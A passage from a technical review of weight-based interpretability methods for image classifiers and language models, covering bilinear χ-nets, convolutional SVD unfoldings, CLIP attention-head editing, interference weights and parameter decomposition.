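The two methods describe the same network. None of its layers looks simple on its own, and an analyst would list between 80 and 230 directions at each connection as reasonably strong. Most of these directions have little effect on the class scores because later layers do not pass them on. This is a serious problem for studies that rank directions one matrix at a time, including the work on convolutional networks and CLIP.

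But part of the gap comes from the constant 1, which takes up one very strong direction at each connection and so lowers the effective dimension. When Dooms and colleagues leave it out, ODT gives an effective dimension of about 14 for every layer. This is a better estimate of how many patterns someone would have to read, and it is still far lower than what layer-by-layer SVD gives.

The constant also shows that this network makes little use of its depth. In the interaction matrices of the first two layers, entries that involve the constant make up about 90% of the total size. Multiplying by a constant is a linear operation, so these layers mostly add patterns together, and most of the multiplication of one pattern by another happens in the third. A χ-net with three bilinear layers is also only slightly more accurate than a χ-net with one (85.4% against 83.8%). So although ODT passed a test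 on a three-layer network, that network probably works much like the single-layer classifiers. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to involve interactions across layers that are harder to interpret.

The truncation test uses real images and supports the claim that the directions ODT ranks highest are sufficient for classifying them. The researchers did not report accuracy after removing the same number of directions chosen by layer-by-layer SVD or at random. Either comparison would show how much of the result is due to the ranking. They found that the classifier's loss dips after they remove about 90% of the dimensions. They are unsure why, but suggest that the weak directions may hold accidental correlations, which do more harm when only some remain.

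The rest of their evidence is illustrative. Since the first two layers are nearly linear, the researchers traced the third layer's eigenvectors directly back to the pixels and drew them. The top eigenvector for each digit resembles a typical example of that digit, and the second often shows its most prominent stroke. A strong negative eigenvector for 5 shows a stroke that would close the top of the digit and make it look like a 9.

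They also worked through one prediction, for a 3 that looks rather like a 9. The largest positive contribution came from a pattern for 9, but many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9 until it was slightly below the score for 3. This is only one image, but the weak directions decided its classification, so an explanation that kept only the strongest few would have given the wrong answer.

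### The price of a deep bilinear network

In the paper's own results, χ-nets are 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than comparable ReLU networks at every depth, although the abstract describes their accuracy as equal. With one hidden layer, the χ-net reaches 83.8% and the ReLU network 85.7%. With four, they reach 86.5% and 88.0%. A four-layer χ-net is about as accurate as a two-layer ReLU network, which reaches 86.4%. The researchers also found that ReLU networks keep improving when they train for longer on the same images, while χ-nets sometimes do not.

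ODT is also hard to run on wide networks, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the width and its memory use with the cube. The table for one layer has about 17 million entries at a width of 256 and would have 69 billion at a width of 4,096. The project's website, CompInterp (2025), describes plans to extend the method to convolutional networks and transformers by using the special structure of their weights.

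In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), three of the same researchers set out what a good explanation should achieve. They argue that the boundaries between layers need not coincide with units that people can understand, because several layers can often be rewritten as one, or one as several. This fits the SVHN result. They also define an explanation's faithfulness relative to a distribution of data, and ask that its internal steps match the network's on those inputs. ODT's error limit does not refer to any images, so it cannot establish this kind of faithfulness. The accuracy test shows that a truncated network classifies house numbers well, but the researchers did not check whether its intermediate steps match the original's on those images. They describe bringing the dataset into the decomposition as ongoing work.

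### Gates that are not purely bilinear

The χ-net keeps the decomposition exact by giving up ordinary nonlinear operations. The CompInterp tutorial on χ-nets explains that these operations make the effect of each input depend on all the others. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed language models still use gated layers with a nonlinear function. Such a layer has no exact table of interactions. One can stack its weight matrices into a single block of numbers, but the network never computes with that block. Anyone who wants a bilinear layer has to train it from scratch.

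Abohwo and Mosen looked for a compromise, a gate close enough to bilinear that its weights would still be readable. In a gated layer, one of the two halves passes through a function σ before the multiplication:

g(p) = (Wp) ⊙ σ(Vp)

If σ(z) = z, the layer is bilinear. Products of this kind have a practical drawback, which Abohwo and Mosen describe for the simplest case, squaring: the slopes that guide training become very small for small inputs and very large for large ones. Their function, Signed Quadratic Shrink or SQS, limits the growth:

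σ(z) = (z − c·sign(z)) / (1 + λ|z|)

They set c to 0.01 and λ to 0.5. The result is close to z when z is near 0, and it levels off towards 2 or −2 as z becomes large in either direction. A z of 1 gives 0.66, a z of 2 gives about 1, and a z of 10 gives about 1.7.

To find the eigenvectors, the researchers follow the single-layer procedure and build interaction matrices from the weights. The result is an exact rewriting of a bilinear layer, but for an SQS layer it only describes a bilinear layer with the same weights. That bilinear layer overstates the SQS layer's output by a factor of 2 where Vp has an entry of 2, and by a factor of 6 where the entry is 10. The error therefore depends on how large the entries of Vp become on real images, which the weights alone don't determine.

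The eigenvectors still closely resemble those of a true bilinear layer, and the most important ones have a similarity of at least 0.95. This is good evidence that the two kinds of layer learn similar weights from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It is weaker evidence that the eigenvectors explain the SQS classifier, because it only compares two sets of weights. Abohwo and Mosen did not measure accuracy after removing eigenvectors. They also chose c and λ partly because those values gave the most interpretable eigenvectors, so other values might give less interpretable ones.

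The change does improve performance. On Fashion-MNIST, the bilinear layer trails the best gated layers by two points, and SQS closes most of that gap, averaging 86.2%. But these accuracies come from two-layer networks and the eigenvectors come from one-layer networks, so nobody has yet shown both benefits in the same image classifier.

### Convolutional filters

Praggastis and colleagues wrote before the work on bilinear classifiers and studied conventional image networks without modifying them. They first had to define the singular vectors of a convolutional layer. The layer's weights form a block with four dimensions, which are the filters (the small sets of weights that the layer applies to each patch), the channels, and the height and width of each filter. A channel is one of the grids of numbers that make up the layer's input, such as the red, green and blue parts of a colour picture.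 SVD works only on matrices, which have two dimensions, so using it requires unfolding the block into a matrix first.

Praggastis and colleagues compare two ways of unfolding a convolutional layer into a matrix. The first unfolding writes each filter as one row. In their small MNIST network, the first layer has 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, so the matrix has 32 rows and 9 columns. The network applies this matrix separately to each of the 676 nine-pixel patches in a 28-by-28 picture. The second unfolding takes the whole picture as input, so each filter gets a separate row for every position, with zeros for the pixels outside the patch. This matrix has 21,632 rows and 784 columns.

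Both matrices give the same outputs, but they have different singular values. For example, a filter with weights (1, 1) can slide along a strip of three pixels. The first unfolding is the single row (1, 1), and its only nonzero singular value is 1.41. The second has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and its singular values are 1.73 and 1. Its top direction is proportional to (1, 2, 1), which covers the whole strip. The singular values differ because neighbouring patches share a pixel, and only the second unfolding includes this overlap.

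The "strongest direction" in a convolutional layer therefore depends on whether the analyst treats the inputs as patches or whole pictures. Praggastis and colleagues choose patches. They argue that this choice matches the way the layer reuses its filters, and that the meaning of the overlap terms is unclear. It also produces far fewer singular values. In the second layer of VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, the first unfolding has 64 singular values and the second has 3.2 million. However, the second unfolding's top singular value is the most that the layer can stretch a whole picture, which is an advantage.

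To support their choice, Praggastis and colleagues used earlier work by Martin and Mahoney on the singular values of well-trained networks. These values tend to have a heavy tail, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest and the values fall off slowly. Martin and Mahoney measured each layer's tail with an exponent, combined the exponents into one score for the network, and found that lower scores went with higher test accuracy. Praggastis and colleagues calculated this score for three families of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Scores from the patch unfolding predicted test accuracy considerably better than scores from the picture unfolding.

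Their results for individual layers are less consistent. In VGG-16, the patch unfolding has the lower exponent, meaning a heavier tail, in layers 2 to 6, while the picture unfolding has the lower exponent in layers 7 to 13. In layer 13 the exponents are 4.02 for patches and 1.75 for pictures.

Even if the patch unfolding had come out ahead in every layer, the evidence would be indirect. The score summarises all the singular values in a network and is used to compare networks. It can help an analyst choose between unfoldings, but it cannot show that a classifier uses a particular singular vector on a given image. The researchers support that claim mainly by argument, citing work by Dittmer, King and Maass on ReLU layers. According to that work, only signals aligned with the largest singular values survive the ReLU, and the researchers infer that these directions must carry the features that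 matter.

The illustrations from Praggastis and colleagues give some reason for doubt. To find out which singular vectors matter for which class, they ran images through the network and averaged each image's signal along each singular vector over all the patches. They counted a vector as significant for a class if its signal passed a high threshold in at least 75% of the test images from that class. Their MNIST example used 50 images of each digit.

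In the second convolutional layer, the top singular vector was significant for all ten digits, so its significance doesn't distinguish between them. Two of the vectors that did separate some digits ranked fifteenth and sixteenth by singular value. One responded to large black areas, and the other to patches with more white and narrow black bands at the edges. Their singular values are 0.90 and 0.88, so the layer slightly weakens both signals. A strong signal doesn't prove that a direction affects the class score, and averaging over patches loses the signal's location. Still, the analysis needed images to pick out these two vectors, because ranking by singular value would not have singled them out.

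For larger networks, the researchers offer only examples. In VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they generated images that strongly activate chosen singular vectors. The images for vectors linked to living things had softer edges than the images for vectors linked to vehicles. In VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, they showed one singular vector shared by two photographs of dogs. They did not measure how removing a direction from any network affects its accuracy.

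### Attention heads in CLIP

CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared vector space. To use it as a classifier, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a daisy", and passes the texts and the picture through the model. CLIP predicts the class whose text lies closest to the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because users can choose the classes after training instead of being limited to a fixed list.

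An analyst can also use the shared space to name directions in the image network. If a direction corresponds to a vector in the shared space, the analyst can look for words whose vectors lie nearby. Gentile and colleagues do this with a method called SITH, which they apply mainly to a version of CLIP whose image network is a 24-layer transformer.

The transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a vector for each, along with one extra vector that eventually represents the whole image. Each layer adds its results to these vectors. Each layer includes 16 attention heads, which move information between vectors. A head's attention pattern, which changes from image to image, sets how much each vector receives from each of the others. Its fixed value-output matrix determines what information moves.

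Gentile and colleagues take the SVD of each attention head's value-output matrix. In each pair of singular vectors, one is a direction that the head reads from the incoming vectors, and the other is a direction that it writes to the outgoing ones. Each head has 64 pairs. They analyse the last four layers, which have 4,096 pairs in all.

They name the written direction with an algorithm called COMP. It first converts the direction into a vector in the shared space, using the matrix that CLIP itself applies at the end of the image network. It then searches ConceptNet, a list of about 1.35 million words and phrases, and proceeds as follows:

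1. Choose the concept most similar to the direction.
2. Subtract the part of the direction that the chosen concepts account for.
3. Choose the next concept by two criteria: how well it matches what is left, and how similar it is on average to the concepts already chosen.
4. Repeat until there are enough concepts, usually five.

Without the second criterion in step 3, the algorithm reconstructs the direction more closely but tends to pick unrelated concepts. For the top direction of one head in the last layer, COMP returns "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two similar phrases. For a head three layers earlier, it returns "two girls", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests a direction for things in pairs. A sensible name may not be evidence that the direction is real.

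Gentile and colleagues describe the method as data-free, and it needs no images to find the directions. The naming step does use images for one correction. CLIP places pictures and texts in somewhat different regions of the shared space, so the researchers subtract an average picture vector, which they calculated from a large collection of captioned photographs.

### Editing CLIP through its singular values

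The editing experiments tested the named directions on real images. The first used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds against backgrounds from the wrong habitat. A classifier that relies on the background will get many of them wrong. The researchers asked a language model to rate how closely each of the 4,096 sets of concepts related to backgrounds or locations. They set the singular value to zero for every direction whose concepts scored 3 or more out of 5.

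In the second experiment, they rescaled the singular values instead of deleting them. For datasets of flowers, aircraft and textures, they identified the concepts relevant to the classes, strengthened the directions whose names were close to those concepts, and weakened the others by up to 20%. As random controls, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen singular values in the first experiment and rescaled the singular values by random factors in the second.

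| Zero-shot accuracy (%) | Original CLIP | Random edit | SITH edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, overall | 73.5 | 72.0 | 82.7 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 47.9 | 45.1 | 70.6 |
| Flowers | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| Aircraft | 36.6 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| Textures | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |

The Waterbirds result is the best evidence in this group of studies that directions read from a conventional network's weights affect its output. Deleting background directions raised CLIP's accuracy on the group of pictures it handled least well by 22.7 percentage points, while deleting random directions lowered it. The control deleted the same number of directions, but not necessarily ones with the same singular values, so the background directions may have been stronger. That seems unlikely to explain the result, since deleting more of the network should reduce accuracy.

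The edit also bears on all three claims an analyst makes about a direction. The deleted directions influenced the output, the pictures varied along at least some of them, and the names were accurate enough to pick out directions that misled the classifier. The edit provides much less support for ranking directions by size, because Gentile and colleagues selected them by name. They would have deleted a direction with a name like "outdoor stalls" even if its singular value were small.

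TextSpan, an activation-based method, does nearly as well. It names whole attention heads by running a large set of images through CLIP. When the researchers delete the heads it links to backgrounds, accuracy is 81.8% overall and 68.0% on the worst group. SITH probably does better because it deletes single directions and leaves the rest of each head intact. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao et al. (2026) raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6% on what they call a popular spurious correlation dataset by removing background concepts found in CLIP's output vectors. Reading the weights is therefore one of several ways to find such directions.

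The gains from rescaling are much smaller, between 0.3 and 1.0 percentage points. For aircraft, rescaling raised accuracy by 0.3 points and random rescaling lowered it by the same amount, so that gain may well be noise. The results for flowers and textures are more convincing because random rescaling barely changed those scores.

A third edit had little effect. The researchers tried to suppress directions that COMP linked to nudity, violence and other unsafe content, so that CLIP would retrieve a safe picture or caption even for an unsafe query. The share of queries with the right item among the top ten results rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for unsafe texts and from 38.9% to 40.4% for unsafe pictures. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reaches 46.3% and 62.3%. Although the test measured retrieval rather than classification, it shows that deleting the directions labelled with a concept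 does not always remove the related behaviour. CLIP may represent unsafe content in many other places, including the parts that SITH does not cover.

SITH leaves out most of the network: the attention patterns, the first 20 layers, and the feed-forward network in every layer, which contains the kind of nonlinear operation that bilinear layers avoid. The researchers list feed-forward layers and attention patterns as future work. They also tried the method one to three layers before the last and found that COMP's reconstructions became less accurate further from the output. One likely reason is that the matrix they use to translate directions into the shared space is designed for the final layer. This is a milder form of the problem that ODT addresses in χ-nets, because a direction's effect depends on what later layers do with it. Decomposing a single matrix is easier to justify in CLIP's last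 layer, where little remains between the head and the output.

Even in the last layer, the singular value is only one factor in a direction's effect. Another is the alignment between the inputs and the reading direction, discussed earlier, and Gentile and colleagues also name the attention scores. Both change with the image. A head could have a large singular value for "red" and still write almost nothing along that direction, either because no patch matches the reading direction or because the head attends to patches that don't.

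## The case that weights mislead without data

A layer's output depends on the activations as well as the weights, in CLIP's attention heads as in every classifier. Some researchers distrust weight-space spectral analysis because a ranking made from the weights alone ignores the activations. For a single layer, we can calculate exactly how much this omission matters.

### Stretch times spread

The singular value decomposition writes a layer's output for an input x as a sum, with one term for each pair of singular vectors:

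Wx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

The output directions u are at right angles and have length one, so the amount of output along u₁ is σ₁(v₁·x). Across a collection of images, σ₁ stays fixed and v₁·x varies. Multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance (its average squared distance from its mean) by the square of that constant, so:

output variance along u₁ = σ₁² × data variance along v₁

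These amounts add up to the total variance of the output.

Suppose a layer stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, and the data have a variance of 0.01 along the first and 1 along the second. The first direction contributes 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 to the output variance, and the second contributes 1 × 1 = 1. Truncating the layer to the first direction, which has the larger singular value, would keep 90% of the sum of squared singular values but only about 8% of the output variance.

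The order reverses whenever the data variances differ by a factor greater than the square of the ratio between the singular values. Pixel variances in images can easily differ by that much. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a pixel that is dark in 99% of images has a variance of at most about 0.01, while a pixel that is fully bright in half the images and dark in the other half has a variance of 0.25. The first pixel therefore needs a weight about five times as large to produce the same output variance. MNIST has many such dark pixels near the edge of the picture, and the digit classifier that Pearce and colleagues trained without noise put large weights on some of them.

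In the extreme case, the data do not extend along a direction at all. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights, however large, have no effect on an input if they read only from directions at right angles to its activations.

### Average contribution and the power to separate classes

In a bilinear classifier, each eigenvector adds λ(v·p)² to a class score, so its average contribution is λ times the average of (v·p)². The data second-moment matrix, M, is the average of each picture vector times its own transpose, and it gives this average for any direction:

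mean contribution = λ × vᵀMv

For eigenvalues of 3 and 1 and second moments of 0.01 and 1, the mean contributions are 0.03 and 1, so the smaller eigenvalue again has the larger contribution. A second moment is the variance plus the square of the mean. The squared mean matters for images because brightness is never negative, so the average image is far from zero.

A large average contribution doesn't make a direction useful for classification. The two-pixel bilinear layer from earlier had eigenvalue 8 for (0.71, 0.71) and eigenvalue −2 for (0.71, −0.71). Its scores for three pictures of equal total brightness are as follows:

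| Picture | First eigenvector | Second eigenvector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| (6, 4) | 400 | −4 | 396 |
| (4, 6) | 400 | −4 | 396 |

The first eigenvector is four times as important as the second when measured by eigenvalue, and about 150 times as important when measured by mean contribution (400 against −2.7). But only the second eigenvector distinguishes (5, 5) from the other two pictures, so taking account of the data has made the ranking worse.

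To tell whether an eigenvector separates two classes, the analyst has to compare its mean contribution to the same score on each class. The difference is λ × vᵀ(M₁ − M₂)v, where M₁ and M₂ are the second-moment matrices of the two classes. Even a large difference may not separate the classes if the contribution varies widely within each one. This calculation needs labelled images, whereas M can be computed from unlabelled ones.

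Output variance has the same weakness, and sometimes the weights give the better ranking. In the example with stretch factors of 3 and 1, suppose that half the pictures are shirts, at 0.1 along the first direction, and half are coats, at −0.1, while position along the second direction depends only on the lighting. The variance along the first direction is still 0.01, so this direction carries just 8% of the output variance, but it contains all the information about the class. Ranking the directions by singular value would correctly put it first, since amplifying a small difference can help a network classify images when that difference separates the classes.

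The formulas therefore show that size alone doesn't establish use, but they do not provide a ranking that does.

### One classifier, many spectra

ReLU networks have another problem, which would remain even if the data varied equally in every direction. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so we can multiply one neuron's weights and bias by ten, divide by ten the weights that the next layer applies to that neuron, and leave every class score unchanged. Scaling all the neurons in a layer by the same factor, as in the doubling example earlier, keeps the singular values in the same order, but scaling only one neuron can change the singular directions.

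The two-pixel layer with rows (1, 3) and (3, 1) has singular values 4 and 2, and its top input direction is (0.71, 0.71), or overall brightness. If a ReLU follows the layer, we can multiply the first row by ten and divide the matching weights in the next layer by ten. The rows are now (10, 30) and (3, 1), the singular values are about 31.7 and 2.5, and the top direction is (0.32, 0.95), which is mostly the second pixel. If we scale the second row instead, the top direction is (0.95, 0.32), which is mostly the first pixel. All three networks give every picture the same score, but an analyst who decomposed the layer would report that it mainly detects brightness in the original network, the second pixel in the second network and the first pixel in the third.

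Training settles on one of these versions. Weight decay, for instance, favours the scaling at which the weights into a neuron and the weights out of it have equal sums of squares, since this minimises the combined sum. The singular values of a trained network are therefore not arbitrary, but they partly reflect how training divided scale between layers, which does not affect how the network classifies images.

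Bilinear layers avoid the simplest form of this problem. Multiplying row a by ten and dividing row b by ten leaves both (a·p)(b·p) and the interaction matrix unchanged. However, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe a more general form, in which inserting a matrix and its inverse between two layers changes the weights but not what the network computes. In the digit classifiers, the matrices could go between the embedding and the bilinear layer. Stretching some of the embedding's 512 outputs and compensating in the bilinear layer would change the eigenvalues and eigenvectors calculated there, although the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues would stay the same. An analyst can remove this ambiguity by multiplying the embedding into the interaction matrix before decomposing it, which gives a single symmetric matrix over pixels that any two networks with the same scores must share.

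### The data distribution inside a data-free measure

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues developed tensor similarity, a measure that compares networks while ignoring such differences in how the weights are written. It applies to networks whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs, such as stacks of bilinear layers. The measure uses no data, but its derivation shows what an analyst assumes by leaving the data out.

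The simplest case is a pair of linear scores, a·x and b·x. One way to compare them is to multiply the two scores for each input and average the products. The result is aᵀMb, where M is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs. If M is the identity matrix, this is a·b, the dot product of the two weight vectors. Taking the dot product of the weights is therefore the same as comparing the outputs on data spread equally in every direction.

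For quadratic scores xᵀAx and xᵀBx, where A and B are symmetric, the answer depends on more than M. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use standard Gaussian inputs, in which every entry is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average product of the two scores is then

2 × (the sum of the products of matching entries in A and B) + (trace of A) × (trace of B)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and on these inputs it equals the average score. An entry-by-entry comparison would leave out the second term, so the researchers choose a metric, or rule for weighting the coefficients, that includes it. With this metric, comparing two polynomial networks by their weights gives exactly the same result as comparing their outputs on standard Gaussian inputs. Dividing by the size of each network puts the similarity on a scale from −1 to 1.

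A similarity of exactly 1 means that one network's output is a fixed positive multiple of the other's for every possible input. Any lower value depends on which inputs are chosen, because two networks can differ a great deal on some inputs and hardly at all on others. The "data-free" measure assumes that inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which images do not. A Gaussian input drawn as a picture would look like static, with every pixel independent of its neighbours and about half of them below zero. In photographs and scanned digits, neighbouring pixels tend to match and none is negative. The researchers want to include inputs unlike real images because this lets them detect a backdoor that ordinary test images would not trigger.

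Ranking directions by singular value similarly assumes that the data vary equally in every direction. If the data have a variance of 1 in every direction, the output variance along each singular direction is the square of its singular value, σ², so the directions with the largest singular values also vary most in the output.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much the Gaussian assumption matters. They trained small bilinear networks to pick the second-highest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine distributions. They compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' outputs on data from the same distribution. The two measures had a correlation above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions, including one in which the four numbers were correlated. The correlation fell to 0.61 when the first three numbers were Gaussian and the fourth was always −10. The fourth number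 was almost never the second-highest, so the networks learned not to choose it, and many of their weights stopped affecting the answer.

The eight good results are encouraging, but they come from networks with four inputs, and an MNIST classifier has 784. On six of the distributions, the networks also got about half the answers right or fewer, because a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x. The exception to the good results has inputs that hardly vary. It may be the most relevant case for image classifiers, which also have such inputs, for example the pixels at the edge of a digit.

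### Interference weights

Weights can also mislead when a layer stores more patterns than it has dimensions. Suppose a network has to copy three inputs to three outputs through a layer with two dimensions. It can represent each input as an arrow in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two, and read each output along the matching arrow. The effective weight from each input to its own output is then 1, and the weight to each of the other outputs is the cosine of 120 degrees, −0.5. The task requires no connection between the first input and the second output, but the weights contain one that is half as large as the required connections. Three arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some unwanted connections are inevitable.

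When only one input is active, a ReLU on the outputs turns any output of −0.5 into 0. If two inputs are active at full strength, their outputs are 0.5 instead of 1. This error matters little if the inputs rarely occur together.

Olah and colleagues trained a larger version of this toy network, with 100 patterns in 20 dimensions. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the real weights were large and positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They then gave the network a more complicated set of connections to reproduce, with 128 patterns in 16 dimensions. The real and interference weights now overlapped in size, so an analyst could not separate them by ignoring the small ones. The researchers call the work very preliminary and have not settled on a definition of interference weights. One candidate is the gap between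 a weight and the value it would have if the network had enough room. Another is any weight whose removal does not worsen the network's performance.

There is some reason to trust the top eigenvectors of the bilinear digit classifiers, because they were similar from one training run to the next, as the real weights were in the toy network.

In a 2026 study for Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million weights, trained on real text. They calculated the direct effect of each part of the model on the other parts and on the score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). This produced about 331 million connections, which they assessed with two measures. A connection's effectiveness is how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much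 removing it would raise the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness. Both measures are averages over large amounts of the training text.

In one example, the model has to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE after reading as far as "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to any next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from the same token, because other parts of the model reliably override it. When it does affect the output, it makes the prediction worse. Ranking the connections by effectiveness instead of size moves the correct ending, "E", up to second place.

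Large weights sometimes do match what a feature (a learned pattern) responds to. In the same model, the largest connections of a feature for Chinese text favour the pieces of code that begin Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, the largest connections favour Arabic script.

Another feature is active at line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from a token's position in the text, but a second path through the model almost exactly cancels them. An analyst who looked at only one path would think position mattered a great deal. The same could happen in an image classifier if two paths led to the same output and the analyst decomposed only one.

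Turner, Wu and Batson found that removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. Removing connections by size raised it far more, which is strong evidence that size is a poor guide to importance in this model. But the explanation was still long even with data, because nearly half of the connections they sampled were helpful on average. That leaves tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model.

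Neither study involved an image classifier. Interference may be less of a problem in a digit classifier that has hundreds of dimensions for ten classes. It could be more serious in CLIP, which has to represent a vast range of concepts.

### When a plausible connection proves nothing

Interference is harder to deal with because some unwanted connections look sensible, unlike the one from "IN" to "utions". *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes one such connection. The paper uses transcoders, which are learned replacements for a language model's layers that split each layer's work into many separate features. Its method, WeightLens, names a feature by finding the tokens and earlier features with unusually large connections to it.

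One feature in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, responds to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. An earlier feature that responds to "plots" and "plotted" is strongly connected to it. When researchers ran those words alone through the model, the matplotlib feature did not respond, though anyone reading the weights would accept the connection as meaningful. The researchers concluded that they could not tell, without looking at inputs, whether the connection mattered in real code or was noise. The weights also linked the matplotlib feature to "receptor", which seems to have nothing to do with plotting. That connection was real, since the word activated the feature on its own and appeared often in the texts that activated the feature most strongly.

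WeightLens runs each candidate token through the model before accepting it. Depending on the model, only 25% to 59% of features had a description that passed this check. Descriptions based on activations were also poor for the features that failed, so some of the difficulty lies in the features themselves.

### Replies from the weights side

One reply is that weights depend on the data, because training creates them from it. When a network learns from an image, each row of its first weight matrix changes by a multiple of that image. The weights along any direction at right angles to every training image therefore keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training includes weight decay. The Neural Feature Ansatz is a stronger version of this idea, since it relates the weight Gram matrix to the average gradient outer product.

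This helps explain why Pearce and colleagues could choose ten eigenvectors per digit by size alone and lose so little accuracy. It protects less against directions that the data rarely occupy. If a pixel is bright in a few training images, those images update its weights, and the images in which it is dark do not correct the updates. This may be how the classifier trained without noise acquired its large weights on edge pixels.

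A second reply comes from testing directions found without data. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method for studying neurons in language models. It converts a neuron's weights into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. For most neurons, no small group of tokens stands out, so ROTATE searches for directions close to the neuron's weights that give a few tokens extreme scores. It then hides those tokens and searches again, up to 50 times for each neuron. The researchers call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

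To test a channel, the researchers asked another language model to write 40 texts that matched its description and 40 that did not. They counted the channel as faithful if the neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts. In two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, 71% and 58% of channels passed, compared with 46% and 47% in two layers of Gemma-2-2B. Random channels passed 17% to 25% of the time, and directions taken from sparse autoencoders, which learn from activations, passed 33% to 49%.

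The researchers also removed single channels. Removing the channel that best matched an input reduced the neuron's activation on that input almost to zero, while removing a different channel barely changed it. Part of this contrast is expected, because the researchers chose the channel most closely aligned with the input. Their test on the neurons' output weights is more convincing. They had the model describe a neuron's output weights in words, and removing a channel cut the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel slightly increased their frequency.

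ROTATE shows that an analyst can find meaningful directions in a conventional network without running it. But in Gemma, about half of the channels failed the test, and the descriptions drew on the texts that activated each channel most strongly as well as on the weights. Two other methods that used only weights did no better than chance, so the results depend heavily on how the analyst chooses the directions. ROTATE looks for directions that single out a few tokens rather than ranking directions by size, so it doesn't address the objection to trusting large singular values or eigenvalues. Most image classifiers have no equivalent of a vocabulary, although CLIP's shared space for pictures and text comes close.

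Like Pearce and colleagues, other researchers change the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is about language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. The remaining weights might be interpreted one at a time, whereas a single weight in an ordinary model may have no recognisable function. Even with these sparse models, the researchers work out what a weight does from the texts in which it matters.

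### Using data to choose the parts

Parameter decomposition is an intermediate position that aims to explain the weights themselves but uses data to decide how to divide them. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) gives the basic reason for using data: a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and the weights don't determine which of the resulting parts the model uses on its data.

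Bushnaq and colleagues compare their method to the singular value decomposition. Both express a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. A singular value decomposition has no more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and its directions must be at right angles. Their method allows more pieces, at any angle, which suits a network that packs many patterns into few dimensions. It also chooses the pieces by their effect on the model's final output, which takes the later layers into account.

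The method learns the pieces from examples. For each input, a second network estimates how important each piece is, from 0 to 1. The model's output should hardly change when pieces with importance 0 are cut by any amount, as long as pieces with importance 1 stay in full. Training adjusts the pieces so that their sum is as close as possible to the original weights and few of them are important for any one input.

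The output also has to stay about the same no matter which combination of unimportant pieces is removed. The online version of the paper explains that two pieces can cancel each other, for example when one adds 5 to an output and the other subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once could miss them. Removing only one changes the output a great deal, so the stricter test counts both as important. The researchers can't try every combination, so they search for the ones that change the output most.

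This standard is much more demanding than a high rank in a list of eigenvalues. It also takes a lot of computation, and most of the results come from small language models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the version that Bushnaq and colleagues build on, which judges how many pieces are in use by running the network on its training data. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended that version to GPT-2-small and found pieces corresponding to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found most of the pieces they examined interpretable.

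Cao and colleagues report that Bushnaq and colleagues' method does not carry over well to larger models. They gave a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one from a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. For one matrix in Gemma-2-2B, the pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 0.20, the same as guessing. Cao and colleagues' own method, which ties each piece to a pattern in the model's activations, scored 0.62. They were testing a competitor's method, but the result suggests that tying the pieces more closely to the data makes them easier to interpret.

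Using data does not remove interference either. Turner, Wu and Batson expect the connections between pieces to contain the same sort of noise they found in their own model, because the pieces still pass information through a limited number of dimensions.

### The evidence from image classifiers

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues have applied tensor similarity to house-number classifiers, but the studies of interference, ROTATE and the parameter decompositions described above all concern language models or toy networks. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) tested a related method on the image classifier MobileNetV3-Small in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*.

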